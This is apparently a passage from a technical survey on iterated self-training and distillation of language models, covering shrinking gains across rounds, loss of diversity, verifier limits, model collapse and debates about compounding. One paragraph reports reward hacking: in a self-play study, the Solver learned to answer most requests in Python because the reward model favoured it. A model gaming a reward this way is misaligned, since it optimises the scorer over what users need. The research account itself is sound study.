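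Later rounds sometimes lowered accuracy. In a variant where Fan and colleagues also told the teacher to reason concisely, the accuracy of Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model, rose from 89.5% to 95.1% in the first round and then fell to 93.2% by the last.

Rebuilding the teacher let the student overtake the teacher it began with. Fan and colleagues tested Qwen3-1.7B at six token limits, with a separate training run for each, and the final student beat the first round's teacher at all six. In Self-Distillation Zero, a single refresh of the teacher restarted progress after it had stalled, which also suggests that rebuilding helps. In ReSAIL, however, agents that became their own next teachers got worse over three rounds unless the training included safeguards against this.

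### When an outside model teaches every round

Sun and colleagues kept the teacher fixed and renewed the questions. In each round, a copy of the student learns through GRPO to write questions that expose useful disagreements between student and teacher. For each token in the student's answer, the question earns

$$s_t = \min\!\left(\frac{\delta_t}{\delta_{\text{ref}}},\,1\right)\omega_t .$$

Here δ_t is the KL divergence between the two models' predictions, computed over the tokens to which either model gives a high probability, and δ_ref is a fixed scale. The factor ω_t is the share of the teacher's probability that falls on the student's top candidates. If the teacher puts 90% of its probability on a token outside those candidates, ω_t is at most 0.1 and the question gets little reward, even if δ_t is large. Other terms in the reward penalise questions that lead to long answers or resemble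 others in the batch. The student then trains on the new questions by on-policy distillation, and in the next round questions are written for the improved student.

The first round raised the average on three programming tests from 29.03% to 40.53%, a gain of 11.50 points. The second added 0.29 points and the third 0.15. These figures use the best checkpoint of each round, so they are an optimistic estimate of what further rounds offer. The teacher scored 55.6%, so the first round closed 43% of the gap to the teacher and the next two together closed less than 2% more. Every round had new questions, so stale questions can't be the reason the later gains were smaller.

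The comparison with Ma and colleagues is only weak evidence that the fixed teacher caused the small further gains. Their second round had new teachers in two subjects and still gained only 5% as much as their first, compared with 2.5% for Sun and colleagues. The teacher in the repeated experiment was also hard for this student to learn from. On a wider set of six programming tests, one round closed 33% of the gap to this teacher but 83% of the gap to a weaker teacher of the student's own size.

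The series from Cao and colleagues has four rounds and a more gradual decline. They wanted to cure small agents of a habit they call stagnation, in which an agent keeps repeating a search or calculation that has already failed. They first fine-tuned the student on successful runs by GPT-4.1. In each later round, the student attempts the same problems once more, and the trainer compares its run τ̃ with the teacher's run τ on the same problem. The loss is

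$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|\tau|}\log\pi_\theta(\tau)-\frac{\beta}{|\tilde\tau|}\log\pi_\theta(\tilde\tau)-f\right)-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(\tau),$$

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, |τ| is the length of a run in tokens, and β and λ are constants. The first term makes the teacher's run more probable relative to the student's, and the second is ordinary SFT on the teacher's run. The margin *f* sets how hard the first term pushes:

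$$f = c_0\big[\alpha\max(0,\Delta S) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{1}[\text{wrong answer}]\big].$$

ΔS is how much more the student repeated itself than the teacher did, on a scale from 0 to 1. With c₀ and α both at 0.5, a wrong run with ΔS = 0.4 gets a margin of 0.35. A correct run that is no more repetitive than the teacher's gets a margin of zero, so training penalizes it less.

For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 770 MATH problems, accuracy and the average repetition score changed like this:

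| | After SFT | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 55.5% | 58.6% | 61.2% | 62.1% | 61.0% |
| Repetition | 0.678 | 0.568 | 0.346 | 0.345 | 0.348 |

Repetition stopped falling after the second round, and accuracy peaked after the third. GPT-4.1 scored 90.4% on the same problems, so the student still had plenty of room to improve. Each round takes about as much compute as the one before, since the student has to attempt every problem again before it can train on the comparisons.

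In a control that is more relevant to this training loop than their main result, Cao and colleagues fine-tuned the student on only its own correct attempts. They tested this on two tasks with two models, averaging three runs of each. Average accuracy didn't improve in any of the four cases, and repetition rose in all of them. On MATH, the repetition score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 0.638 to 0.766. They saw no reason to run a second round. A correct attempt can still contain a lot of pointless repetition, so a filter that checks only the final answer leaves that repetition in the training data.

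### Restarting with new data each time

Of the five, only Bai and colleagues restart training every round. Their agent operates ordinary software using screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. After each round, they look for queries the current model fails and applications in which it is weak. The teachers produce new demonstrations for the failed queries, and people record additional ones. Bai and colleagues then train a fresh model from the same checkpoint on the whole revised set. They say this transfers improvements "through curated data instead of inherited optimization drift", the same reasoning that led Tencent to restart *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0*.

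Before each RL stage, the new SFT model attempts each candidate task eight times, and only tasks it solves between one and seven times are kept. This limits training to tasks that can give GRPO-style methods a signal, but it also means that training scores can't be compared across rounds. As the model improves, the tasks it always solves drop out and harder ones come in, so a much better model can begin its RL stage with about the same average score as its predecessor.

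Bai and colleagues plot the benchmark scores of successive checkpoints but warn against treating the slopes as controlled evidence of convergence or scaling, because the teachers, demonstrations, range of applications and RL tasks all changed between rounds. They give single-stage numbers only for the final round's RL, which raised the score on held-out tasks from 0.734 to 0.770 after 800 updates, though the score fell to 0.762 by 1,000 updates.

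The finished agent scored 86.2 on OSWorld-Verified, a test of everyday desktop tasks, compared with 73.3 for Qwen3.7, an earlier general model. The gain also reflects about 40,000 new tasks and a large collection of human demonstrations. Without a comparison that uses the same data but skips the restarts, it is unclear how much the repeated rounds contributed.

### Extrapolating from the gains

One way to estimate where a series will end is to assume that each round gains a fixed fraction *r* of what the previous round gained. If the first round gains *g* points and *r* is below 1, the total approaches

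$$g + gr + gr^2 + \dots = \frac{g}{1-r}.$$

The total gain grows without limit if *r* is 1 or more and levels off if *r* is below 1.

The series from Cao and colleagues is long enough to try this. Its first two gains are 3.1 and 2.6 points, so *r* = 2.6/3.1 ≈ 0.84. The forecast total gain is then about 19.2 points, from 55.5% to 74.7%. The forecast gains for the third and fourth rounds were 2.2 and 1.8 points, but the third round added 0.9 and the fourth lost 1.1. Recalculating after the third round gives *r* = 0.9/2.6 ≈ 0.35 and a final level of 62.6%, about 12 points below the first forecast.

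The forecast is unstable because it divides by the small difference between two noisy gains. Four more correct answers out of 770 after the second round would have made the second gain equal to the first, and the formula would have predicted unlimited improvement. Four more correct answers after the first round would have lowered the forecast to about 64%. Differences of this size can easily arise by chance. If a tenth of the problems switch between right and wrong from one round to the next, the score change has a standard error of about 1.1 points.

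The ratios also depend on the starting point. This model solved 27.8% of the problems before any fine-tuning, and SFT on GPT-4.1's runs then added 27.7 points. Counting SFT as the first round would make the first ratio 0.11 instead of 0.84.

When scores are near their ceiling, gains appear to shrink faster than they do. On IFEval, one of the two instruction tests used by Ma and colleagues, the student went from 84.2% to 93.8% in the first round and to 95.4% in the second. The second gain is 17% of the first, but the student could gain at most 6.2 points in that round. Ideal RL multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor in every round, so the logarithm of the odds is a fairer scale. On that scale, the second gain is 30% of the first, which is still a slowdown but a less severe one. Below 50%, where most of the six-round series from Fan and colleagues lies, gains in percentage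 points appear to shrink more slowly than they do. The ceiling can't explain why the students of Cao and colleagues and Sun and colleagues levelled off, since both were still far below their teachers. The next section covers other causes.

Changes between rounds also affect the ratio. In the average that Ma and colleagues report, the second gain is 5% of the first, but this average includes software, which had no new teacher. For maths and instructions alone, the figure is 8.5%. In the experiment by Bai and colleagues, so much changed between rounds that a ratio would be little use for judging the loop itself.

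Most of these series come from a single training run each, so nobody knows how much the scores would vary between runs. Sun and colleagues averaged three runs, which makes it fairly safe to say that their second and third rounds added little. Their third gain is about half of their second, but that ratio isn't reliable. It would fall to 0.13 if the second-round score were a tenth of a point higher, and rise to 1.3 if the score were a tenth lower.

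## Why gains shrink over rounds

Gains shrink long before a student catches up with its teacher, likely in part because each round of training uses up some of what the next round needs. The model's answers become more alike, and it starts to always solve problems that were once useful for training. Each round also removes mistakes that a judge can recognise, leaving those the judge misses.

### Loss of variety

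In *SPECTRUM*, Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured variety over five rounds of a simple self-training loop, without RL or a verifier. In each round, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a small programming model, wrote 16 programs for each of 291 short Python tasks. They fine-tuned the model on all 4,656 programs, including wrong, empty and duplicate ones, and the updated model wrote the next set. After each round, they tested the model on 500 other tasks.

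They needed a new measure, because pass@k can't show how varied the correct answers are. Suppose two models each solve a task half of the time. One always writes the same correct program, and the other chooses evenly among four. Their pass@k is identical at every *k*, but four correct answers from the first model contain one distinct program, while four from the second contain about 2.7 on average. Long and colleagues therefore reduced each correct program to its syntax tree, which ignores formatting and most choices of variable name, and counted the different trees. If *a* is the pass rate and q_j the share of correct programs with structure *j*, the expected number of correct structures in *k* attempts is

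$$C_k = \sum_j \big[1-(1-a\,q_j)^k\big].$$

With 16 attempts per task, the results were:

| Round | Ordinary loop: pass@1 | Ordinary loop: correct structures | With remedy: pass@1 | With remedy: correct structures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 37.92% | 4.02 | 37.92% | 4.02 |
| 1 | 38.42% | 3.81 | 37.84% | 3.85 |
| 2 | 39.15% | 3.63 | 38.36% | 3.77 |
| 3 | 39.65% | 3.37 | 39.05% | 3.66 |
| 4 | 40.79% | 3.19 | 39.78% | 3.59 |
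| 5 | 41.30% | 3.09 | 40.18% | 3.61 |

In the ordinary loop, pass@1 rose in every round, and the gains didn't shrink. But the model was also losing nearly a quarter of its correct structures, which pass@1 doesn't show. In a separate test with 64 attempts per task, the loss was about a third, from 12.8 structures to 8.5.

A loop that makes existing successes more frequent gains by raising pass@1 toward pass@k at large *k*. The gap between pass@1 and pass@64 narrowed from 34 to 29 points over the five rounds. About 3.5 points came from the intended rise in pass@1, and the other 1.6 came from a fall in pass@64, from 72.0% to 70.4%. The fall amounts to only eight tasks in a single training run, so it could be chance, but such a loss would leave less for later rounds to gain.

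The sampling rule probably explains much of the narrowing. The model wrote its training programs at a temperature of 0.8, which makes its usual way of writing a program a little more likely in every round. Long and colleagues also tried a version of the recipe from Zhang and colleagues, with a temperature of 1.5 and stricter truncation. The model then kept 93% of its structures, but its pass@1 fell from 37.8% to 36.0%. The original recipe had added 13 points in one round with a much larger model, and its success there doesn't automatically carry over to a small model or to repeated rounds.

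The remedy in the table, also called SPECTRUM, changes how the model writes its training programs. Before each round, the software measures which directions in the outputs of two attention layers most affect the model's predictions of 50 fixed reference solutions. It then scales each direction by

$$\frac{1}{1+\tau(1-\mu)},$$

where μ runs from 0 for a direction with no measured effect to 1 for the one with the largest. Long and colleagues set τ to 1, so no direction loses more than half of its strength. They restore the normal weights before fine-tuning, and the change reaches the next model only through the programs.

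In the 64-attempt test, this preserved 90% of the original number of correct structures, compared with 66% for the ordinary loop. Pass@64 was 2.2 points higher and pass@1 was 1.1 points lower. A control run with the same 50 references but half of the directions removed completely preserved only 65.5%, so the references alone don't explain the benefit.

Different syntax trees can express the same algorithm. On a coarser measure that compares only a program's control flow, SPECTRUM's advantage over the control was too small to distinguish from chance. The loop also lowered performance outside its training tasks. On 200 introductory problems from another benchmark, APPS, pass@16 fell from 41.5% to 35.5% with the ordinary loop and to 34.0% with SPECTRUM. Explicitly asking for several approaches, as RRV and colleagues did, is a more direct way for a developer to get different methods of solution.

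### When the judge stops finding mistakes

Selection can only help while the judge is able to tell better answers from worse ones. Song and colleagues, in *Mind the Gap* (2024), study models that judge their own answers, and they call the relevant quantity the generation-verification gap. It is the average quality of the model's answers after weighting them by the model's own verdicts, minus their average quality before. With right-or-wrong answers, a pass rate of *p*, and a judge that accepts a fraction *a* of wrong answers and rejects a fraction *b* of right ones, it comes to

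$$\text{gap} = \frac{p(1-b)}{p(1-b)+(1-p)a} - p .$$

A model with a pass rate of 40% might accept 30% of its wrong answers and reject 10% of its right ones. Of every 100 answers, it would keep 36 right ones and 18 wrong ones. Right answers would then make up 67% of the kept set, a gap of 27 points from the original pass rate. A student that fits the kept answers perfectly would start the next round with a pass rate of 67%.

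How much a second round helps depends on why the judge makes mistakes. If its errors are random, the same error rates apply in each round, and the pass rate goes from 67% to 86% and then to 95%. If its errors are systematic, it always accepts some kinds of wrong answer and always rejects others. After one round, the only wrong answers left are the kinds it accepts, so it approves everything the student writes, the gap is zero, and the pass rate stays at 67%. Both judges have the same error rates in the first round, so a developer can't predict how many rounds will help by measuring those rates once.

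When a model judges its own answers, its errors are likely to be closer to systematic, because the false belief that produced a wrong answer can also lead the model to approve it. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and concludes that refining its own text usually stops helping a model within a few iterations. It also reports that models often fail to correct an error even after someone has pointed out where it is. Checks that don't depend on the model's beliefs, such as running a program on new inputs, can help the model keep improving for longer.

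### What sharpening can reach

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* analyses a judge with no knowledge beyond the model's own probabilities. The reward for a response is its log-probability, so the model earns most for the response it already considers likeliest. Putting r = log π₀ into the formula for ideal RL gives

$$\pi_1(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{\log \pi_0(y)/\beta} = \pi_0(y)^{\,1+1/\beta}.$$

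With β = 0.5, each round cubes the probabilities and rescales them. Suppose a model has three possible responses to a question:

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 50% | 78% | 99% |
| Response B | 30% | 17% | 1% |
| Response C | 20% | 5% | 0.03% |

If A is correct, the pass rate rises by 28 points, then by 21, and then has only 1 point left to gain. If B is correct, the same training almost eliminates the correct response. Over a set of questions, the pass rate approaches the share on which the model's most likely response was correct at the start. Sharpening is valuable because the model learns to give that response reliably without searching for it, but after a few rounds there is little left to sharpen. The most likely response is a single text, so when many different texts lead to the same final answer, it may not contain the answer the model reaches most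 often.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, extend the analysis to repeated rounds with a limited number of samples. They define a "policy condition number",

$$\kappa_t = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*\mid x)}\right],$$

where y\* is the model's likeliest response to prompt *x* in round *t*. In the example above, κ falls from 2 to 1.28 and then to 1.01. For long responses it can be enormous. If the likeliest token has a probability of 99% at each of 1,000 positions, the whole response has a probability of about 0.004%, and κ is about 23,000.

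Their first theorem concerns a single round with *n* samples. They count the round as a failure on a prompt if the new model still gives its favourite response a probability of at most one half. There are cases in which every method of this kind fails with a probability of at least roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0\log|\Pi|}{n}},$$

where |Π| is the number of models the training could choose from. When κ₀ is as large as the number of samples, no method can make a single round reliable in the worst case.

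The second, more hopeful result is that the influence of a poor starting model shrinks exponentially over repeated rounds, and the remaining error falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of samples. This explains why several rounds can work where one fails. It also suggests why later rounds add less. Once the starting model's influence is gone, halving the remaining error takes four times as many samples.

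For their guarantee, Fu and colleagues assume that training can reach the best model for its objective. They also assume that, on every prompt and in every round, the model's most probable response keeps at least some minimum probability and a clear lead over the second most probable. That response need not be correct, so the theorem guarantees only that the model becomes consistent. Any gain in accuracy depends on how often the model's most probable responses were correct to begin with. A falling κ also means that probability is concentrating on one response, which Long and colleagues would count as a loss of variety.

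### Running out of useful problems

As the model improves, more problems stop producing the mix of right and wrong answers that GRPO learns from. At a pass rate of 10% or 90%, about 57% of groups of eight answers contain both, and the share drops quickly below 10% or above 90%. Counting the problems with pass rates between 10% and 90% therefore gives a rough estimate of how much useful material is left.

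The following numbers are invented. A training set has 1,000 problems, and each round of RL multiplies the odds of a right answer by 7.4, the ideal result for β = 0.5:

| Number of problems | Pass rate before | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 1% | 7% | 36% |
| 100 | 5% | 28% | 74% |
| 150 | 30% | 76% | 96% |
| 250 | 60% | 92% | 99% |
| 200 | 80% | 97% | 99.5% |

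Before the first round, 600 problems have pass rates between 10% and 90%. That number falls to 250, 200, 100 and zero over the four rounds. The average pass rate rises from 36% to 57%, 70%, 77% and 80%, so each gain is smaller than the last. Training is equally effective in every round of this example, and the gains shrink only because fewer problems remain in that range. A real run would probably slow down sooner, since the trainer would get fewer informative groups each round.

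The obvious remedy is to add harder problems, and a model can write them itself. Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, use one model in two roles. Given a special prompt, it acts as the Challenger and writes instructions. Without that prompt, it acts as the Solver and carries them out. One step goes like this:

1. The Challenger writes *N* instructions.
2. The Solver writes *G* responses to each, and a reward model scores them.
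3. Each response gets an advantage equal to its score minus the average for that instruction.
4. Each instruction gets an advantage equal to the average score over all instructions minus its own average, so the Challenger learns to write instructions on which the Solver does badly.
5. The trainer updates the shared weights for both roles, with a penalty for drifting from the original model.

Kuba and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and compared the resulting models with the original on AlpacaEval, a set of instructions on which GPT-4o picks the better of two responses. The self-play model, which trained on its own instructions, won 40.6% of the comparisons, and a model trained with GRPO on an existing set of instructions won 40.9%. Because ties are possible, the original model would win only a third of comparisons against itself, so both methods gained about seven points. The model's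 own instructions were therefore about as useful for training as the existing set.

The method still relies on outside information, because a separate reward model, Skywork-Reward, scored the responses. In some runs with a different reward model, the Solver learned to answer most requests in Python, whether or not that helped, because the reward model gave such answers higher scores. Kuba and colleagues fixed this by having the original model also rate each exchange on a seven-point scale for clarity and usefulness, and adding that rating to the rewards of both roles. They report that training could then continue more or less indefinitely, but this doesn't mean that the model keeps improving.

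The Challenger's instructions also show a problem with rewarding difficulty alone. After 500 iterations, one example was a question about how Montessori and traditional classrooms differ in their approach to student projects. After 1,000, another was a request for steps to build a submarine that dives to 100 metres on a single scuba tank of air. In maths or programming with right-or-wrong rewards, a Challenger could get the highest reward by writing impossible problems, and the Solver would learn nothing from them. Rewarding the Challenger for problems with pass rates near 50% would avoid this, but each new problem would still need a correct answer key or test suite. If the model writes that too, its mistakes can end up in the verifier.

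New problems don't always keep gains from shrinking, either. Sun and colleagues gave their student model new questions in every round, and it still gained almost nothing after the first.

### Model collapse

Training on model output can also make a model worse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) showed this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate a replacement for the whole dataset, trained the next model on the replacement, and repeated the process. Rare content disappeared first, and later models produced increasingly distorted text. Keeping 10% of the original data in the mix made the damage much smaller.

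Rare content disappears first because each model learns from a sample of its predecessor's answers. If 1% of a model's answers use a certain method, a sample of 100 answers will miss it 37% of the time. When that happens, a successor that fits the sample perfectly will never use the method, and neither will any model trained on its output. Real language models also lose rare content, but more slowly, because they generalise from other text and rarely reduce the probability of anything to exactly zero.

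Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that the damage came from throwing away the old data. They compared replacing the data in every generation with adding each generation's output to everything collected before. In a simple linear model, replacement adds the same amount of error each time, so the error after ten generations is ten times the error after one. When the data accumulate, the newest batch is only 1/*i* of the total in generation *i*, and its contribution to the squared error shrinks to 1/*i*². The total is then at most

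$$1+\frac14+\frac19+\frac1{16}+\dots = \frac{\pi^2}{6}\approx 1.64$$

times the error of the first generation, however long the process continues. They found the same contrast in small language models trained on short stories. Keeping the original data therefore prevents the runaway decline, although it gives the model no new skill.

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, make a more general argument about self-improvement. Their first point is one that an earlier section derived, that exactly copying one's own output changes nothing. Finite samples do change the model, but they lose diversity on average. Finally, they use the data-processing inequality, a theorem about mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. If P is the world and a model Q_{t+1} learns only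 from the output of its predecessor Q_t, then

$$I(P;Q_{t+1}) \le I(P;Q_t).$$

The successor can't contain more information about the world than its predecessor did. An earlier version of the paper also argued that collapse follows whenever the share of outside data in training shrinks towards zero, as it might for an increasingly autonomous system. Hackaday's *Why Model Collapse In LLMs Is Inevitable With Self-Learning* presented this argument to a popular audience as a reason why models constantly need new human-written data.

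Zenil and colleagues have since withdrawn the claim about shrinking shares as too strong. If a fraction α_s of the data in generation *s* comes from outside, then after *t* generations the part of the original error that remains is

$$\beta_t = \prod_{s<t}(1-\alpha_s).$$

Suppose the outside share falls from 1/2 to 1/3, then 1/4 and so on with each generation. After 99 generations, only 1% of the original error is left, and the rest eventually disappears. If the share instead falls from 1/4 to 1/9, then 1/16 and so on, about half of the error remains forever. The result depends on the sum of the shares over all generations. This formula ignores sampling error, however. If every generation also adds a new random error of the same size, the first sequence is too weak to stop those errors from accumulating, so the sample size would have to grow as well.

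### What a verifier changes

The premise of the closed loop fails when a verifier brings in information from outside. Let V be the verdicts of a proof checker or a test suite. The next model now depends on both its predecessor and the verdicts, so the inequality becomes

$$I(P;Q_{t+1}) \le I(P;\,Q_t,V),$$

and the right-hand side can be larger than what the predecessor knew. Zenil and colleagues accept this. They list proof checkers, experiments and measured performance as sources of correction, and none of these has to involve new human writing.

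They also tested the difference in a toy setting with 48 binary sequences, each produced by a hidden rule. A program started with eight known digits of a sequence and had to find the rule among 11,250 candidates. Over 14 cycles it added one digit at a time to its evidence, either its own prediction or the true value:

| Source of each new digit | Accuracy on the next 64 digits | Hidden rule found |
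|---|---|---|
| The program's own prediction | 53.8% | 2.1% |
| The true value at a random position | 99.0% | 87.5% |
| The true value where the candidate rules disagreed most | 100% | 100% |

In all three versions, the program's chosen rule agreed perfectly with the evidence it had accepted, so internal consistency could not show which version was learning. The experiment did not involve a language model, and it makes the verifier look more useful than it would be for one. A program told that a binary digit is wrong can infer the right digit, but a language model told that its ten-page proof is wrong learns little about how to correct it.

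On average, a right-or-wrong verdict supplies at most

$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information, where *p* is the pass rate. That is 1 bit at 50%, 0.47 bits at 10% or 90%, and 0.08 bits at 1% or 99%. A loop with a perfect verifier doesn't have to degenerate, but on a fixed set of problems the verifier has less and less to add as the model improves. New problems restore the supply.

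The earlier version of the paper also claimed that a verifier must be perfect for the argument to fail, but that requirement is too strict. The language-model judge that accepted a third of wrong answers on MATH-500 still multiplied the odds of a right answer by 2.5, which counts as outside information as long as the judge's verdicts don't simply duplicate the model's own. Zenil and colleagues make a stronger point when they warn about verifiers that are themselves trained models. If the verifier is trained on the output of the model it judges, the two can end up sharing the same mistakes, and training then has no outside information to correct them.

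Even a perfect verifier accepts every correct answer, so it gives no information about which correct methods are worth keeping. The mix of methods in the training data still depends on what the model already tends to produce, and rare methods can drop out. If 1% of correct answers to a problem use an unusual method and the trainer keeps two answers, the method appears in the training data for that problem only about 2% of the time. With 40 answers, it appears 33% of the time. Restarting from the base model limits this loss, because the base weights still contain the rare method even if the latest training data don't. Keeping correct answers from earlier rounds also helps, for the same reason that accumulating data prevents collapse.

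## Carrying the gains into a newly pretrained model

A developer who has run out of useful problems for one base model can still transfer what that model learned to a new one. The developer adds the old reasoning model's answers to the training data of a newly pretrained model, often a larger one, and then trains the new model with RL. This loop is much slower than a round of supervised fine-tuning and RL, because each pass includes a full pretraining run.

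### How one generation feeds the next

The loop goes like this:

1. The old reasoning model answers a large set of prompts, with as much computation per answer as the developer can afford.
2. A verifier removes the wrong answers, and a second model may cut false starts out of the right ones.
3. The developer pretrains a new base model and adds this text at one of three points: in pretraining itself, in SFT, or in mid-training, a shorter phase between the two in which the model still predicts the next token but on selected material.
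4. The new model goes through RL, and its answers become data for the generation after it.

In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert sees little use in separating mid-training from SFT when the goal is to get a model started on reasoning.

The new model learns the old model's skills by training on text the old model generated. The old weights don't fit a network of a different size, and using the old model as a token-by-token teacher would be risky because the new model was pretrained separately. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, a larger outside teacher made the student worse at maths.

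A new base model can have three advantages that another round of training on the old one can't provide. It may have more capacity, so that it does in a few tokens what the old model had to write out at length. It may have learned more in pretraining, which matters if a proof depends on a theorem that the old model never learned. And it may start with higher pass rates, so that more of the groups sampled in RL contain a success. Suppose the old base solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts. A GRPO group of eight attempts then contains a success only 0.08% of the time. If better pretraining raises the pass rate to 1%, the figure is 7.7%, and if SFT on the old model's answers to related problems raises it to 5%, the figure is 34%, about 420 times what it was with the old base.

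### The case for compounding

In January 2025, the pseudonymous writer gwern argued that a model like o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, was valuable mainly as a source of training data for its successor. Whenever o1 eventually reaches a right answer, developers can delete the dead ends from its reasoning and train the next model on what remains, so that the new model reaches the answer more directly.

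His argument depends on a trade-off between search and model quality. A network that searches for even a short time can match a network hundreds or thousands of times larger, so its answers resemble data from a model that nobody can build yet. But more search soon stops helping, and then only a better network can improve the search. Developers could therefore alternate between searching and improving the network, as AlphaGo Zero did. If that works, a laboratory has good reason to keep its strongest models private and sell small, cheap ones distilled from them.

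In the discussion that followed, one participant asked whether "distillation" was the right word for training a larger model on a smaller one's output. gwern replied that expert iteration had always allowed this. The next apprentice can be any network that accepts the same input, and starting from an untrained one can help if the old one has picked up biases or stopped improving. Developers usually keep training the old network because that takes less compute.

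gwern soon qualified the argument himself. He added that o1-style training might turn out to be a trick that raises benchmark scores once, after which progress returns to its normal pace. He wanted to see "real far transfer", meaning that skills learned on maths and code carry over to very different tasks. Later in the discussion he said that he expected the approach to level off, because most tasks have nothing like the rules of Go to settle who won. Even in maths, software can confirm that a proof is valid but not that the theorem was worth proving. He thought OpenAI was probably wrong about how far the gains would generalise, though he also thought that mastering maths and programming alone would be a huge step.

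Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, described a related process in July 2024, in a passage that the blogger Willison reposted. Karpathy argued that pretraining makes models memorise the internet because examples of good thinking come mixed with facts. He concluded that models have to get larger before they can get smaller, because people need the larger models to help rewrite the data into a better form. He called this "a staircase of improvement", with each model helping to write the data for the next.

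Karpathy's staircase, however, ends at a "perfect training set". He expects that even a network like GPT-2, from 2019, would seem smart by 2024 standards if trained on it, though a little weak on chemistry. He attributes the gains to separating thinking from trivia, and mentions neither RL nor a verifier. His account supports the idea that one model can prepare data for another, but not that the gains keep growing.

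### Does reinforcement learning amplify enough?

The pass@k results from Yue and colleagues led one forum commenter to doubt the whole loop. The commenter argued that if RL with verifiable rewards only makes a model more reliable at what its base could already do, it doesn't amplify anything in the sense of iterated distillation and amplification, so there is nothing new to distil. After a reply, the commenter conceded that the objection was considerably weaker because the study had tested fairly small models, while the most dramatic gains had come from much larger ones.

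Even if the objection is right, RL still helps the loop. Suppose the base model solves a problem 2% of the time and the RL model 60%. A correct answer then takes an average of 50 attempts from the base model and fewer than two from the RL model. With a good verifier, either model could produce correct solutions for training the next generation, but for hard problems the difference in attempts can determine whether a developer can afford the compute to build the dataset. New skills would still have to come from the new pretraining, and each generation would inherit only a more reliable use of the old ones.

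### Are there enough problems?

A second doubt concerns scale. The forum post *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* argued, among other things, that AI progress had come to depend on spending more and more computation per answer, which would make the first superhuman programmers very expensive to run. Its author withdrew that point after a commenter suggested that distilling the written reasoning would probably solve the problem. (In 2026 the author also added a note to the top of the post: "It looks like I was wrong!" The note doesn't mention distillation.)

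Another commenter objected that nobody had shown that such a loop works at the scale of pretraining. Other developers had roughly matched o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, on benchmarks by training on only 15,000 to 120,000 problems. The commenter took this as a sign that problems with checkable answers are scarce and that the benefit might come only once. But the commenter added that even a one-time benefit might be enough for AI to take off within a few years if developers also kept scaling up pretraining.

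A set of 120,000 problems with 40 correct answers each, at 6,100 tokens per answer (about the average for DeepSeek's maths data), would yield roughly 29 billion tokens. That is 0.2% of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek pretrained V3. Supplying a tenth of the pretraining data this way would take about six million problems. But 29 billion tokens would be plenty for SFT, so the small amount casts doubt on reasoning data as a new direction for scaling, and much less on its use as a head start for RL.

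More problems would help only if someone could supply the answers. One participant in the discussion of gwern's comment asked where the feedback would come from, and suspected that people had written most of the questions and answers for o1. If so, people would have to keep writing harder ones, and training could never reach problems far beyond what they can check. gwern suggested accepting any solution with the right final answer at first and requiring rigorous proofs once the model improved. The participant objected that someone would still have to know the final answer. Others replied that most useful tasks are easier to check than to do, and that simulators could check many of them.

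Formal proofs are one way to avoid the problem, because software can check them without an answer key. Another participant expected models to translate ordinary proofs into formal ones fairly easily, but admitted underestimating the task after trying it with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a difficult integral. That was one attempt with a model from early 2025, so it is weak evidence of what later models can formalise.

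### Can reasoning improve without limit?

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI safety, observed that AI companies were relying on RL with verifiable rewards, apparently because language models don't reason well enough for repeated amplification to improve them without limit. He asked whether the problem is with language models, human reasoning, or reasoning itself. If it is with human reasoning, even an ideal version of Christiano's scheme, in which people consult more people without end, would have stalled. If it is with reasoning itself, no reasoner could improve without limit just by thinking more and learning from the result.

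In the most detailed reply, one commenter blamed both language models, whose faults they considered fixable, and reasoning itself, because thinking longer can't make up for missing evidence and it often takes far less effort to go and look. In weather forecasting, for example, small measurement errors grow until they ruin the forecast, however clever the forecaster is. The same commenter acknowledged that much of the progress from RL consists of working something out slowly and then learning to do it fast. Another commenter accepted this but noted that it requires a good sense of which ideas are worth trying. They thought the checkable maths and code on the internet might teach a model that sense up to human level and somewhat beyond, but expected the method to stop producing gains eventually.

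These replies are consistent with the earlier result that, in a closed loop, a model can't learn more about the world from its predecessor's output than the predecessor knew. This limit affects maths least, because a proof needs no new measurements. A loop that trains on maths could therefore run for a long time without teaching the model more about medicine or the economy.

### What developers have documented

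Some steps in this loop have been documented. NVIDIA trained a teacher for Nemotron 3 Ultra on reasoning written by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so one company's reasoning model helped train another company's newly pretrained one. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the stronger model, whereas the student in gwern's loop is meant to become stronger than its teacher, which is harder to achieve by imitation.

Lambert thinks this use of outside models is most valuable when a lab enters a subject where it is behind. The lab collects prompts, gets answers from a leading model, and uses them for a first round of SFT. The datasets contain around a million prompts, and good prompts are often harder to get than good answers. A lot of work remains after this first round, including more filtering and extensive RL.

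Two of his observations complicate the staircase idea. First, the strongest model often isn't the best teacher. The open projects OpenThoughts and OLMo both had trouble switching to stronger teachers, and a smaller model often worked better. Second, he thinks distillation matters less than it used to, because labs have expanded RL and SFT now accounts for a smaller part of the final performance. The head start could still matter, however, if RL would have had too few successes to learn from without it.

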